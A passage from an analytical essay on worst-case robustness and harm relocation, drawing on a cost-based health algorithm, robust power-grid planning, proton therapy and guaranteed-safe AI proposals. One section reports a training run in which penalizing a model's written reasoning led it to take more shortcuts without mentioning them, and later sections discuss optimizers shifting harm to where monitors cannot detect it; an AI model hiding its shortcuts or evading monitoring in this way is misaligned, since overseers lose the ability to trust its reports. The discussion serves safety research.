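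Such comparisons can overstate the performance of methods that train without group labels. Developers train many versions of a network and then choose one. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) points out that every method in its comparison, including those designed to work without group labels, uses group information to select the version with the highest worst-group accuracy. A developer who doesn't know the groups can't select this way and might choose a version that performs poorly on one of them. This problem is more serious for harm relocation than for a benchmark, whose designers knew the groups in advance and built the test around them.

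Preference training for language models raises the same question about groups of users. Liu and colleagues don't answer it with their language-model task, because they average its scores over all prompts. A policy could raise that average while giving worse answers to people who write in a less common dialect.

### How hard the optimizers searched

A classifier has little opportunity to relocate harm. It can shift its errors between groups, but it can't create a group that wasn't in the data or build something that moves harm elsewhere, such as a chimney. The model in the autocomplete study had some influence on the world, since bad service drove users away, but that damage was a side effect of averaging and not something an optimizer searched for. In the trap bandit, the agents had only two actions. Good results in these settings support the claim that a worst-case constraint protects the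 members of its set, provided the training generalizes. They are weak evidence about what a capable optimizer does when the constraint rules out the easy ways to relocate harm.

The policies of Liu and colleagues acted in a simulated world, with a proxy that omitted a variable people care about. But the study reports one finished policy for each method, after at most 500 rounds of training in the simulated tasks. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem concerns the end of optimization, when the optimizer has exhausted its options, and the recommender in their example improved outcomes at first and became harmful only later.

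A direct test would train a series of increasingly strong optimizers under the same constraint and measure several variables that both the specification and the uncertainty set omit. If the set only displaces harm, those variables should worsen faster with the constraint than without it. If the set also keeps behavior close to what is familiar, as the general max-min version appeared to, they should change little. The pandemic simulator already computes political cost, so an experimenter could run a first version of this test by saving policies at regular intervals during training and scoring each on that variable.

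## What systems in use show

Benchmark designers choose which variable the proxy leaves out, but operators of hospitals and power grids may use a measure for years before anyone checks what it omits. Some of these fields also design against explicit sets of errors, and their records show how often the actual errors fall within those sets.

### A health program that selected patients by cost

Many US health systems run programs that give extra nursing and primary care to patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so a commercial algorithm scores each patient using the previous year's insurance claims. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used tool in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*.

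One study compared the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the program and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

The algorithm predicts medical spending, which its developers treated as a measure of need, and doesn't use race. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably in part because they face more barriers to care. Black patients therefore tend to be sicker than White patients with the same predicted costs. To estimate the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients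 below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A worst-case constraint over racial groups could easily have missed this problem. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients who scored in the top 5%, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. A verifier that checked the accuracy of cost predictions in every group would have found little wrong, because it would have measured the wrong harm even though its set included the right groups.

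The hospital's records did contain a better measure. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new predictors on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The table describes the 3% of patients each predictor scored highest.

| Training target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
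| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients, while doctors' judgment had raised it much less. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random from patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have raised the share to 26.9%.

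The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Retraining the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The original disparity comes from a system in operation, and the reduction is a result of retraining it on real records. Obermeyer and colleagues were working with the manufacturer to put a better predictor into use, but they did not measure its effect on patients.

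### Harm that moved and harm that nobody saw

In October 2026, Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that, during a training run, it had accidentally subjected a model's written reasoning to a penalty for taking shortcuts. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

This is close to harm relocation as defined for the city, because the unpenalized quantity got worse as the penalized one improved. The shortcuts became harder to see, but the figures don't show whether they also did more damage. Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have seen an improvement that was at least partly false.

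The health algorithm is a weaker example. The gap in spending existed before anyone trained a predictor on it. Obermeyer and colleagues showed harm that nobody had seen, but they did not compare the program with an earlier one that had no algorithm. The choice of target did matter, because selecting for cost gave Black patients fewer places than selecting for illness would have. Optimization therefore turned a gap in spending into a gap in extra care, but there is no evidence that it moved harm somewhere new or that a stronger optimizer would have widened the gap.

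A developer who measures a harm that was merely unseen can expect it to stay where it is while they correct the target. But if optimization moved the harm, it may move again once the new measurement becomes part of the objective.

### Planning a power grid for every demand in a set

Some power plants need hours to start, so grid operators decide a day ahead which ones to switch on, a decision called *unit commitment*. The next day, they adjust the plants' output to match demand. The conventional method plans for the forecast and adds spare capacity, called reserves, to cover forecast errors.

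Operators usually set reserve requirements for a whole grid or a few large zones, so the requirements don't account for exactly where a shortfall occurs. Suppose a grid meets its requirement with 100 megawatts of reserve in the north. If demand rises by 100 megawatts in the south and the line between them has room for only 60, the south is 40 megawatts short. An optimizer that buys the cheapest reserve isn't penalized for choosing reserve that can't be delivered, because the requirement counts only the total. Van Caelenberg, Stratigakos and Spyrou (2026), in *Constructing Deployment Scenarios for Reserve Deliverability via Adaptive Robust Optimization*, note that a significant portion of one type of reserve was undeliverable in California in 2018.

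Bertsimas, Litvinov and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Robust Optimization for the Security Constrained Unit Commitment Problem*, replaced the reserve rule with a worst-case constraint. Their uncertainty set D gives each location a range of possible net demand, and a budget of uncertainty limits how far the locations can deviate together. The model chooses the plants to switch on, x, to minimize

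commitment cost of x + the maximum over d in D of (the minimum dispatch cost given x and d)

The inner minimum makes the method *adaptive*. The operator chooses the plants before knowing demand but can adjust their output afterwards, so a plan only has to allow a workable response to each d. A plan that fixed every plant's output in advance would need to be far more cautious.

The study simulated the method on real data from ISO New England, which runs the grid for six US states and more than seven million customers. The method was not tested in running the grid. In the simulations, it had advantages in both cost and operation over the usual practice of adjusting reserves. Gordon van Welie, ISO New England's chief executive, wrote that the tool makes the grid more reliable, lowers dispatch costs, and remains effective as uncertainty grows. He described the savings as sizable but gave no figure.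 Three of the study's five researchers worked for ISO New England.

Later simulations suggest why planning for the worst case can save money. In *Adaptive Robust Optimisation for Frequency-Constrained Market Clearing Problem* (2026), schedules based on a single forecast cost 37–76% more in total than robust ones at the higher levels of uncertainty. Correcting the forecast-based schedules on the day cost two to five times as much. With a robust schedule, the operator pays for flexibility in advance, which is worthwhile if demand often departs from the forecast and emergency corrections are expensive.

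The two-stage model still gives the operator too much foresight. It lets the operator choose output for the whole day after seeing the whole day's demand, whereas a real operator must act in the morning without knowing the evening's demand. This order affects what the operator can guarantee, as it did for the factory controller that couldn't see its filter. In *Multistage Adaptive Robust Optimization for the Unit Commitment Problem*, Lorca, Sun and colleagues (2015) let information arrive in stages. In simulations that included a real grid with 2,736 nodes, their method significantly outperformed both forecast-based and two-stage planning on cost and reliability.

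### What grid operators adopted

ISO New England put part of this research into practice in its Do Not Exceed project. A wind farm's output depends on the weather, so the operator can't tell it how much to produce, but it can set an upper limit. On May 25, 2016, the operator began sending wind farms this limit, normally every five minutes (ISO New England, *ISO-NE incorporates wind-powered resources into real-time dispatch with Do Not Exceed Dispatch*, 2016). A farm may produce anything between its own minimum and that limit. Hydro plants whose output varies with river flow joined in April 2017.

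*An evaluation of algorithms to solve for do-not-exceed limits for renewable resources* treats the choice of limits as a two-stage robust problem, where the grid must be able to handle any wind output inside the range. The operator can enforce the top of the range by ordering a wind farm to produce less than the wind allows. The operator can't prevent output from falling when the wind drops, so it still needs a forecast and other plants in reserve.

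The position of the range determines how much wind power the grid wastes. *Data-Driven Do-Not-Exceed Limits* (Qiu, Li and Wang, 2015) simulated a small grid with two wind farms, using 1,240 hours of wind data. The original method made the ranges as wide as the grid could handle, favoring places where electricity was expensive. These ranges contained only 37.5% of actual wind outcomes. Within the same physical limits, Qiu and colleagues instead chose ranges to contain as many observed outcomes as possible, which raised the share to 87.9%. They also considered planning for the worst probability distribution consistent with limited data, but noted that it was overly conservative and hard to compute.

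In 2019, ISO New England's *Wind and hydro resources incorporated into the Day-Ahead Energy Market* credited the project with better price formation and greater use of cheap renewable power. This evidence comes from operation, but it is the operator's own assessment and doesn't isolate the effect of the robust calculation. The project covers only the dispatch of wind and river power, so it doesn't show that ISO New England uses the method of Bertsimas and colleagues to choose which plants to switch on.

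Elsewhere, operators mostly use simpler protections. *Unified Diagnostics for Quantifying AC Operating-Point Robustness Under Injection and Topological Uncertainties* (2026) describes market scheduling that handles uncertainty through reserve requirements and a list of contingencies, such as a line failure. Van Caelenberg and colleagues write that operators increasingly use probabilistic forecasts to size reserves, that some now add a few extreme scenarios to the day-ahead plan, and that full multistage robust models are impractical.

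Their proposed set is a compromise that limits both the forecast error at each location and the total error across the grid. An algorithm finds the error that does the most damage to the current schedule, adds it to the list of scenarios, computes a new schedule and repeats. Operators' hand-picked scenarios assume that demand is too high everywhere or too low everywhere, but the most damaging case the algorithm found often had errors in opposite directions at different locations. In simulations on a standard test grid, its schedules came close to the intended reliability and did better than those based on hand-picked extremes. The worst scenarios also changed with the schedule, so a list fixed in advance could have missed them even though the underlying set was adequate.

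### Proton beams that may miss by a few millimeters

Radiation therapists use proton beams because protons release most of their energy just before they stop. A well-aimed beam can therefore deliver a high dose to a tumor and very little to the tissue behind it. But if the tissue in front is denser than it appeared on the scan, the beam stops too early and part of the tumor may get too little radiation. If the tissue is less dense, the beam travels too far and can damage healthy organs. The patient may also lie a few millimeters out of position.

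In conventional X-ray treatment, planners usually handle such errors by aiming at the tumor plus a margin around it. This works poorly for protons, because an error can change the shape of the dose as well as its position and leave the middle of the tumor with too little dose. In robust planning, planners instead list possible errors and calculate the dose under each.

van Dijk, Steenbakkers and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Intensity Modulated Proton Therapy (IMPT) Increases Estimated Clinical Benefit*, tested the two methods on scans from ten people with head and neck cancer. Their robust plans considered seven positions, one correct and six shifted by 3.5 millimeters, and three beam ranges, one correct and two wrong by 3%. This gives 21 scenarios. The software scores each scenario by the dose to the tumor and to healthy organs, then adjusts the beams mainly to improve the worst score.

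A plan passed the final test only if, in every error scenario, at least 98% of each target volume received at least 95% of its prescribed dose. For the high-dose target, prescribed 70 gray (the unit of radiation dose), that threshold was 66.5 gray.

| | Margin-based proton plans | Robust proton plans |
|---|---|---|
| Average target dose without errors | 68.6 | 68.5 |
| Average of the lowest target doses with errors | 64.4 | 67.5 |
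| Plans that passed in every scenario | 1 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

The doses in the table are the amounts that 98% of the high-dose target receives. Without errors, the two methods look the same, so checking only the intended dose would have missed the difference. The test also included shifts in 20 directions not used to make the robust plans. All of these shifts were 3.5 millimeters, so the result doesn't show what happens under larger errors.

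When nothing went wrong, the robust plans gave a less even dose than the margin-based plans. The gap between the higher and lower doses within the high-dose target was 4.2 gray for the robust plans and 2.4 gray for the margin-based plans. With errors, the robust plans had the smaller gap, at 5.8 gray compared with 7.4.

Van Dijk and colleagues compared how the robust proton plans and X-ray plans would affect healthy tissue. In the seven patients who stood to gain most, the estimated risk of a dry mouth was 17 percentage points lower with the proton plans, and the risk of swallowing problems was 8 points lower. This is good evidence for proton therapy, but it doesn't measure the drawback of robustness, because the type of beam also changed. *Interval Analysis-Based Optimization* defines that drawback for X-ray treatment as the dose a robust plan gives to healthy organs. All the figures from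 van Dijk and colleagues come from simulated errors on real scans. The ten patients received X-ray treatment.

### Treatments checked after delivery

*Quantification of beam size impact on intensity-modulated proton therapy with robust optimization* describes robust planning as mainstream in clinics worldwide. *NRG Oncology Liver Proton SBRT and Hypofractionated Radiation Therapy* reports that 17 of 18 surveyed proton centers that treat the liver took steps to make their plans robust. Eleven centers considered position errors of 5 millimeters and five considered 3 millimeters, so specialists in the same treatment don't agree on the size of the uncertainty set.

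In *Daily Head and Neck Treatment Assessment for Optimal Proton Therapy Planning Robustness*, Chang, Shaaban and colleagues (2023) tested these two sizes against delivered treatments. They recalculated the dose for 203 sessions from daily scans of six patients, then checked whether it fell within the range each set predicted.

| Dose outside the predicted range | 3-millimeter set | 5-millimeter set |
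|---|---|---|
| Targets, patients treated at the primary site only | 27.6% | 19.5% |
| Targets, patients also treated in the neck nodes | 43.7% | 12.2% |
| Healthy organs, too high or too low | 15.1% | 8.4% |
| Healthy organs, too high | 2.0% | 0.9% |

The target dose often fell outside the 3-millimeter range, but usually by a small amount. The average miss was 0.2% of the prescribed dose in the first group of patients and 1.0% in the second, and the largest was 5.2%. Chang and colleagues recommended the 3-millimeter set because they considered these deviations acceptable and wanted to spare healthy tissue. Their comparison doesn't measure how much tissue the smaller set spares, because they optimized every plan with 3 millimeters and used 5 millimeters only to calculate a wider range.

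These results are probably better than a clinic would see across all its patients. Chang and colleagues excluded anyone who needed a new plan during treatment. Replanning is common in head and neck cancer because tumors shrink and patients lose weight. A set of position and range errors doesn't include these changes. Clinics handle them by rescanning patients and replanning when necessary.

### Why these sets are workable

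Practitioners in both fields can calculate the consequences of an error. An engineer who knows where demand will rise can compute the flow on every line, and a physicist who knows how far a patient has shifted can compute the dose to every organ. The harm is also a variable in their models. In the *Proceedings to the 60th Annual Conference of the Particle Therapy Cooperative Group*, Rojo-Santiago, Habraken and colleagues describe evaluating 100,000 simulated treatments for each of 80 clinical plans.

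Operators who repeat a task often can measure how large their errors usually are. A grid produces new forecast errors all day, and a clinic positions patients every morning. *A Review of the Robust Optimization Process and Advances with Monte Carlo* gives a rule for X-ray margins of 2.5 times the typical systematic error plus 0.7 times the typical random error. If both errors are 1 millimeter, the margin is 3.2 millimeters. Following the rule gives the tumor a 95% chance of receiving the prescribed dose. In the *Proceedings to the 61st Annual Conference of the Particle Therapy Cooperative Group*, Alkhiat, Fager and colleagues studied whether their hospital could reduce its allowance for proton treatment of brain tumors from 4 millimeters to 3. They used 20 patients' positioning records and a clinic's machine data.

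The optimizers also control only a few things. One switches power plants on and sets their output, and the other sets the direction and strength of beams. Neither can affect the wind or the patient's movements, so past errors still predict future ones fairly well even when the optimizer improves greatly. Optimization can still make a plan more sensitive to those errors, as the margin-based proton plans show, but the set can reveal this sensitivity because it contains the errors that matter.

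For a general AI agent, the ability to calculate consequences is the first of these conditions to fail. An agent that writes software, sends messages and spends money acts largely through other people and programs. No equation gives every way a company's staff might respond to a message, and an uncertainty set wide enough to include every response would prevent the agent from sending most messages.

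Repeated data also help less with agents. Many copies of an agent may produce millions of records, but a capable agent is useful partly because it finds plans that nobody has tried, and past records may not cover those plans. Its choices can also change the errors, as the penalty in Google's training run changed how often the model disclosed its shortcuts. A proton clinic can tolerate frequent small misses because it divides the dose over dozens of sessions, whereas an agent may delete a database or publish private records in a single step.

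Developers can restore some of these conditions by limiting what an agent can do. An agent that only schedules factory maintenance has a short list of actions, known machinery and years of repair records, so its developers could choose an uncertainty set much as a grid operator does. For a more general agent, developers could still copy the do-not-exceed limits for quantities they can measure and cap, such as spending or the number of files it may change, but they have no comparable way to measure how badly a message misleads its reader.

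## Arguments about paralysis, cost and competitiveness

Some critics think worst-case rules generally lead to excessive caution, like that of an agent that can send almost no messages. In a 2024 discussion on the forum LessWrong, one argued that once a set is wide enough to be useful, every action looks catastrophic. The critic directed this objection at the maxmin rule of infra-Bayesianism and the safety plans of Dalrymple and Bengio, but admitted to not giving the full argument.

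### The paralysis objection

One could argue that uncertainty sets risk paralysis. Developers use them for features of the world that they understand too poorly to assign probabilities. For almost any action, someone can describe a chain of events through those features that ends in disaster. Even publishing a train timetable could put someone on a train where their presence leads to disaster. To leave such a chain out of the set, the developer has to judge it too unlikely to matter, which is the kind of judgment the set was supposed to replace. If the developer makes many such judgments, the result is close to an ordinary probabilistic model, but without them every action's worst case includes a disaster.

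The result then depends on the decision rule. A verifier with a fixed limit on harm rejects every action. The maxmin rule still picks one, but only by comparing disastrous worst cases, so a remote possibility can decide the choice. Under another rule, *maximality*, an agent prefers one action to another only if it has the higher expected value under every distribution in the set, and may take any action to which no other is preferred. A very wide set then causes the opposite failure, because almost no action is preferred to any other and the agent may choose Plan B.

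The two-district city shows how restrictive this defense can be. If the verifier knows only the mean and must keep each district at or below 10, it can approve only plans with a mean of at most 1. Plan A's output would drop from 100 to about 11 if it fell in proportion to pollution. The verifier could still approve closing the factories. But if the specification also covers illness from cold, and the uncertainty set includes the possibility that a hospital depends on the factories' waste heat, the verifier must reject closure too, and the city has no permitted plan.

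A better-informed set avoids this. When engineers could predict the small district's share of exposure to within 5 percentage points, the verifier approved Plan A and rejected the variant of Plan B. That set was wide enough to change the decision but still left a good plan available. The sets of position errors in proton therapy are also useful without stopping treatment. So the objection does not hold for all useful sets. But engineers built these sets from knowledge of where smoke goes and how far patients shift, so the objection is much stronger for harms that nobody can trace.

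The objection also fits some versions of the criticized plans better than others. The critic linked to a discussion of an early plan by Dalrymple (davidad). By March 2024, Dalrymple had marked that draft, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, as largely outdated by his programme document for ARIA. Bengio's published method doesn't require safety in every conceivable world. Bengio and colleagues compare the problem to consulting a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. If all members are equally credible, the only safe course is to heed whoever predicts the most harm. If some are less credible, the verifier can give their theories less weight, which makes the bound tighter but more likely to be wrong.

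An adjustable level of caution avoids paralysis, but someone has to choose the level. The paper's small bandit experiment gives critics some support, because the most cautious settings blocked almost everything and no setting was clearly better than ordinary averaging.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate a related objection, that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. They answer that the most worrying scenarios involve AI systems that can reliably carry out complicated plans. If AI can predict the world well enough to do that, they argue, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. They add that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

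The second point is sound, but the first doesn't settle the question for omitted variables. A system can succeed by predicting only what its plan depends on and correcting mistakes along the way. Plan C's designer has to know that tall chimneys carry smoke out of the city, but doesn't have to know who lives where the smoke lands. A verifier has to know that too, so it may need a more complete model than the optimizer it checks.

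### Beliefs and the guidance people want from them

DiGiovanni, who defended indeterminate beliefs at greater length in *Should you go with your best guess?* (2025), rejected the argument that people should narrow their beliefs to avoid paralysis. He replied in the LessWrong discussion that people should not shape their beliefs to get the guidance they would like, and that evidence too weak to support a single distribution is still too weak when admitting this makes decisions harder. He attributed the conclusion that almost everything is permissible to a demanding moral view that asks people to weigh all of an action's effects on the long-term future.

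This reply is about what to believe, so it doesn't give a verifier any action to approve. It does identify a bad way out of paralysis, in which a developer whose product fails under a set of plausible conditions removes conditions until it passes. The smaller set produces a more convenient answer, but nobody has learned anything that makes containment more likely. The developer could instead measure more, accept a higher limit on harm, or change the decision rule, all of which have drawbacks that other people can see and dispute.

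The critic preferred to maximize expected utility with a single distribution, citing theorems that show other policies can be dominated. DiGiovanni answered that these theorems don't determine which distribution to use. This gap is serious for a safety verifier because two developers can both be consistent and still disagree by a factor of a thousand about the chance of a toxic release.

### Measuring harm against doing nothing

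One response to paralysis is to count only the harm that an action adds. Suppose the city's planner values each plan by its output minus damage to health. Plan B harms the small district only when the wind is unfavorable. The uncertainty set also includes a flood that no plan can prevent.

| | Ordinary conditions | Unfavorable wind | Flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the factories | 0 | 0 | −1,000 |
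| Plan A | 100 | 100 | −1,000 |
| Plan B | 130 | −170 | −1,000 |

All three plans have a worst case of −1,000, so the maxmin rule can't choose between them. If closing the factories counts as doing nothing, the planner can treat the first row as the baseline and subtract it from the others. The flood then adds nothing to either plan's harm. Plan A is never worse than the baseline, while Plan B is 170 worse when the wind is unfavorable.

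Ammann keeps such comparisons in the current version of ARIA's programme, where a specification may limit how much the system raises the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a more detailed definition of harm, in which each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1 and the model includes a default utility that represents what is normal in the context. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome with utility below the default and some alternative event would have led to a better outcome.

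For example, suppose a resident's utility is 1 − exposure/100 and the default is 0.9, the utility at an exposure of 10. Plan B leaves residents of the small district at 0.5. Plan A would have left them at 0.91, so choosing B instead of A harms them. If smoke from a distant wildfire would raise their exposure to 50 under every plan, no plan causes that harm.

The default lets the optimizer worsen clean air until exposure reaches 10 without causing harm in this sense. A baseline of doing nothing can also be lenient. If old factories already expose the small district to 50 and the baseline is to leave them running, a new plan that keeps exposure at 50 adds no harm. Limits on the harm each company adds don't limit the total. Five companies could each add 9 to the same district's exposure and stay within a limit of 10, but together they would raise it by 45.

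A baseline also doesn't answer the widest version of the objection. If the set includes a possible explosion that Plan A would set off, Plan A looks unsafe again. The set may also include a disaster that running the factories would prevent, but the comparison never counts that against closing them. Doing nothing always passes, and it may be the only option that passes if the set is wide enough.

### Regret instead of absolute value

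The *minimax regret* rule is less favorable to inaction. For each state in the set, the planner finds the best plan and measures how far every other plan falls short of it. The planner then picks the plan whose largest shortfall is smallest.

In the table, closing the factories has a maximum regret of 130, because Plan B would have earned that much in ordinary conditions. Plan A's maximum regret is 30, and Plan B's is 270, the gap between 100 and −170 when the wind is unfavorable. The rule picks Plan A because its maximum regret is the lowest. The flood doesn't affect the choice, since every plan has zero regret there. Such a rule also penalizes the kind of permanent caution that lost the infra-Bayesian agent about 40 points per run in worlds without a trap.

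The drawback is that the optimizer can offset the harm with higher output. Suppose Plan B's output rose from 130 to 350 while the damage it does under unfavorable wind stayed at 300. Its value would be 350 in ordinary conditions and 50 under unfavorable wind. Plan A's maximum regret would then be 250 and Plan B's only 50, so the rule would pick Plan B, although the people in the small district would be no better off. A limit on their exposure would still rule out Plan B.

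Minimizing maximum regret also has the original problem if the uncertainty set is wide enough. If for every plan, including closure, there is a state in which only that plan causes a disaster, then every plan has an enormous maximum regret.

### Budgets of uncertainty and the price of robustness

The baseline and regret remove disasters that every plan shares. A *budget of uncertainty* removes cases in which too many things go wrong at once. Bertsimas and Sim developed the best-known version in 2004, for constraints that add up many uncertain terms:

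a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b

Here the planner chooses the amounts x, and each coefficient aᵢ may differ from its expected value by up to dᵢ. For full protection, the planner must assume that all n coefficients take their worst values together. Bertsimas and Sim let the planner assume that at most Γ of them do. The planner then leaves enough room for the Γ errors that would add most to the total. If Γ isn't a whole number, one further coefficient can move part of the way to its worst value. Protection ranges from none at Γ = 0 to full at Γ = n.

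They called the resulting loss in the objective the *price of robustness*. It can be low because independent errors partly cancel. If the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, the probability of violating the constraint is at most

exp(−Γ² / 2n)

Their numerical example is a packing problem with 200 items and a weight limit of 4,000. The expected weights run from 20 to 29, and each may be wrong by up to 10%. Without protection, the best selection is worth 5,592. Full protection reduces this to 5,283, a loss of 5.5%. With Γ at 36.8, the value is 5,506, a loss of 1.5%. The formula above then bounds the chance of exceeding the weight limit at 3.4%, and a sharper bound they derived gives 0.57%.

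The discount depends on having many independent terms. For the formula to give 1%, Γ must be about three times the square root of n. That is 43 of 200 coefficients or 429 of 20,000, but nearly all of them when there are only 10.

This creates two problems for defending against harm relocation. First, budgets let a planner protect a limit on a total with little loss of performance, but protecting groups requires a separate limit for each one. The constraint on the small district may contain only one uncertain number, and any budget of 1 or more lets that number take its worst value. A smaller budget would rule out the full error in that district by assumption. Budgets therefore help a grid operator who adds up demand from many places more than they help a city that promises clean air to each neighborhood.

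Second, the uncertainty set doesn't protect against cases in which more than Γ things go wrong, and the optimizer may choose plans that make those cases likely. Suppose 200 factories can save money by buying the same cheap fuel, whose sulfur content the model doesn't record. If the fuel is bad, all their emissions rise together. In the packing example, a shared cause that raised every weight by 10% would bring the total to about 4,300. If that cause had a 5% chance of occurring, the constraint would fail at least 5% of the time, almost nine times as often as the sharper bound allows. That bound assumes independent errors, and the optimizer would have chosen a plan that violates this assumption.

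### Finer models where a bound causes a rejection

A developer can also keep the wide set and refine it only where it makes the verifier reject a valuable plan. The developer then splits the relevant state, as in abstraction refinement, or installs a sensor, and checks the plan again. The city would need to measure only the streets that determine whether a promising plan passes.

If the set is sound, this gives the optimizer no unwarranted freedom, because finer distinctions can only lower an upper bound that was already valid, and approved plans don't need to be checked again. But if the original set omitted something, the procedure corrects mistaken rejections but not mistaken approvals, because investigators only examine rejected plans to see whether the danger is real and never check approved plans for what the set missed.

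Repeated attempts add to the risk. Suppose an investigation wrongly clears a dangerous plan 2% of the time, and the errors are independent. An optimizer that submits 50 dangerous plans then has a 64% chance of getting at least one approved. The developer would need to limit the number of appeals, or demand stronger evidence as the number grows.

### Monitoring and shorter deployments

Run-time monitoring lets the developer use a narrower set, provided the system stops when reality falls outside it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that switching off a controller can itself be dangerous, as it would be in a moving car, so their self-driving car example has two specifications. The full specification applies in the scenarios the designers modeled. In other scenarios, a backup system that relies on weaker assumptions takes over, and only a smaller core of the specification applies. Ammann describes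 certifying the main controller, monitor and backup controller together, so that the proof also covers the handover.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving a system for a limited time. The verifier then has to check only a short period, and the system moves to a safe mode if it doesn't pass again. With a one in a thousand chance of model error per step, their discount gives 90% confidence over 100 steps and 99% over ten. But ten consecutive ten-step approvals bring confidence over the full 100 steps back to 90% if nobody detects errors in between. If the checks caught nine in ten errors before they did any harm, that confidence would rise to about 99%. This gain comes from detecting errors, and shorter approvals create more chances to do so.

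The optimizer can again move harm to wherever the monitor can't detect it in time. Plan C would trigger no alarm, because the village has no sensor. A time limit also lets the optimizer delay harm, since a plan could store toxic waste in barrels that start to leak a month after the approval expires. To rule this out, the specification would have to include the condition the system leaves the world in, and the model would need a variable for the barrels.

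### Costs that repeat

A safety guarantee that avoids paralysis may still make a system too expensive to compete. Dalrymple and colleagues claim that guaranteed safe systems could plausibly remain competitive with systems without guarantees. They argue that testing has to start again for each new AI system, which tempts developers to cut corners. They expect that specifications and verification tools, once built, would serve many systems at a much lower cost for each.

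Suppose the tools cost £50 million to build and £0.5 million per system to use, while thorough testing costs £3 million per system. The tools would pay for themselves after 20 systems. AI that writes proofs would lower the cost of both building and using the tools, and progress since 2024 strengthens this part of the argument.

Dalrymple and colleagues' argument covers the cost of producing a guarantee but leaves out the value of the safe or profitable actions that uncertainty sets forbid. This loss doesn't shrink with reuse. By choosing Plan A, the city gives up 30 units every year. Better verification tools don't change this unless they also allow a narrower set. If the unrestricted optimizer improves, the loss may even grow from 30 units to 50.

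### When rivals deploy without guarantees

Suppose two companies sell the same product at 1 per unit, and each spends 95 a year. One is verified and follows Plan A, so it makes 100 units and earns a profit of 5. Its rival follows Plan B, makes 130 units and earns 35. The rival can cut its price to 0.8 and still earn 9, but the verified company would lose 15 if it matched that price.

The verified company's owners bear the cost first, and its customers share it if they agree to pay more. People living near the rival's factories get no protection in either case. If the verified company fails and its customers switch to the rival, the rival may expand and pollute more. Harm would then have moved from one company to another, even though the verified company kept its guarantee.

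Governments can change who pays through regulation or liability. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that, above some threshold of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate safety before they deploy. Both companies would then follow Plan A, and buyers would pay for the lost output through higher prices. Under liability, if the rival had to pay 40 for the damage to the small district, Plan B would no longer be worth its extra 30 units. However, courts can only assign that cost if someone measures the damage and traces it to the rival, which is hardest to do for harm that no model records.

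Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest that proof certificates could help parties who don't trust each other. They compare the certificates to the inspections that made some nuclear treaties possible, since each side could check a certificate for itself. The parties would still have to agree on the uncertainty set, because a rival could easily obtain a valid proof by choosing a narrow one. They would also need to know that the proof applies to the system actually in use, which Ammann lists among the open problems of ARIA's programme.

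### Uses that could absorb the cost

A guarantee is easiest to sell when the buyer would otherwise suffer the harm. A water system operator loses a great deal if an attacker gets in, so it has reason to pay for a verified firewall even if no other operator does. Dalrymple and colleagues list several narrow products that could soon be valuable, including computers that provably can't be logged into without the right credentials and DNA synthesizers that provably can't produce certain pathogens. The synthesizer mostly protects people other than its buyer, so its adoption would probably require regulation as well.

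Software also avoids much of the paralysis problem. A proof that a firewall blocks every forbidden connection covers every packet an attacker could send. This uncertainty set is enormous, but the firewall still works because the code determines what happens to each packet, and the specification concerns only that. In the 2024 framework's example of translating programs between languages, the world model consists mainly of the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do.

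Ammann cites some evidence from real systems. In a programme run by the US defense research agency DARPA, verified components, including the seL4 microkernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on systems that included a manned helicopter. Such proofs have historically become much harder to write as systems grow, and ARIA hopes that AI will change this. Omitted variables remain a danger even in verified systems. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some of them by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs didn't cover.

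Verification may also help AI companies build better products. In his 2025 interview with ARIA, Dalrymple said that a proof checker provides feedback during training that is much harder for a model to game than a set of tests, because the proof has to cover all cases. A company might then adopt the tools to improve its models' coding rather than as a safety expense.

A general assistant is in a weaker position because its users notice every refusal, can switch to a competitor immediately, and rarely suffer the harm their requests cause to others.

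### ARIA's change of course

ARIA originally designed its £59 million programme to address both the technical problem and the problem of rivals. It planned to build a *gatekeeper*, which it described as an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. ARIA hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through such a system, by showing that AI could bring economic benefits under mathematical guarantees.

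In the May 2026 programme document, Ammann writes that timely international consensus on this approach has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient. The £18 million went to mathematical tools instead of specialized machine learning. Dalrymple had said in the ARIA interview that he would probably have selected no team for the machine learning work, because he expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the needed capabilities soon.

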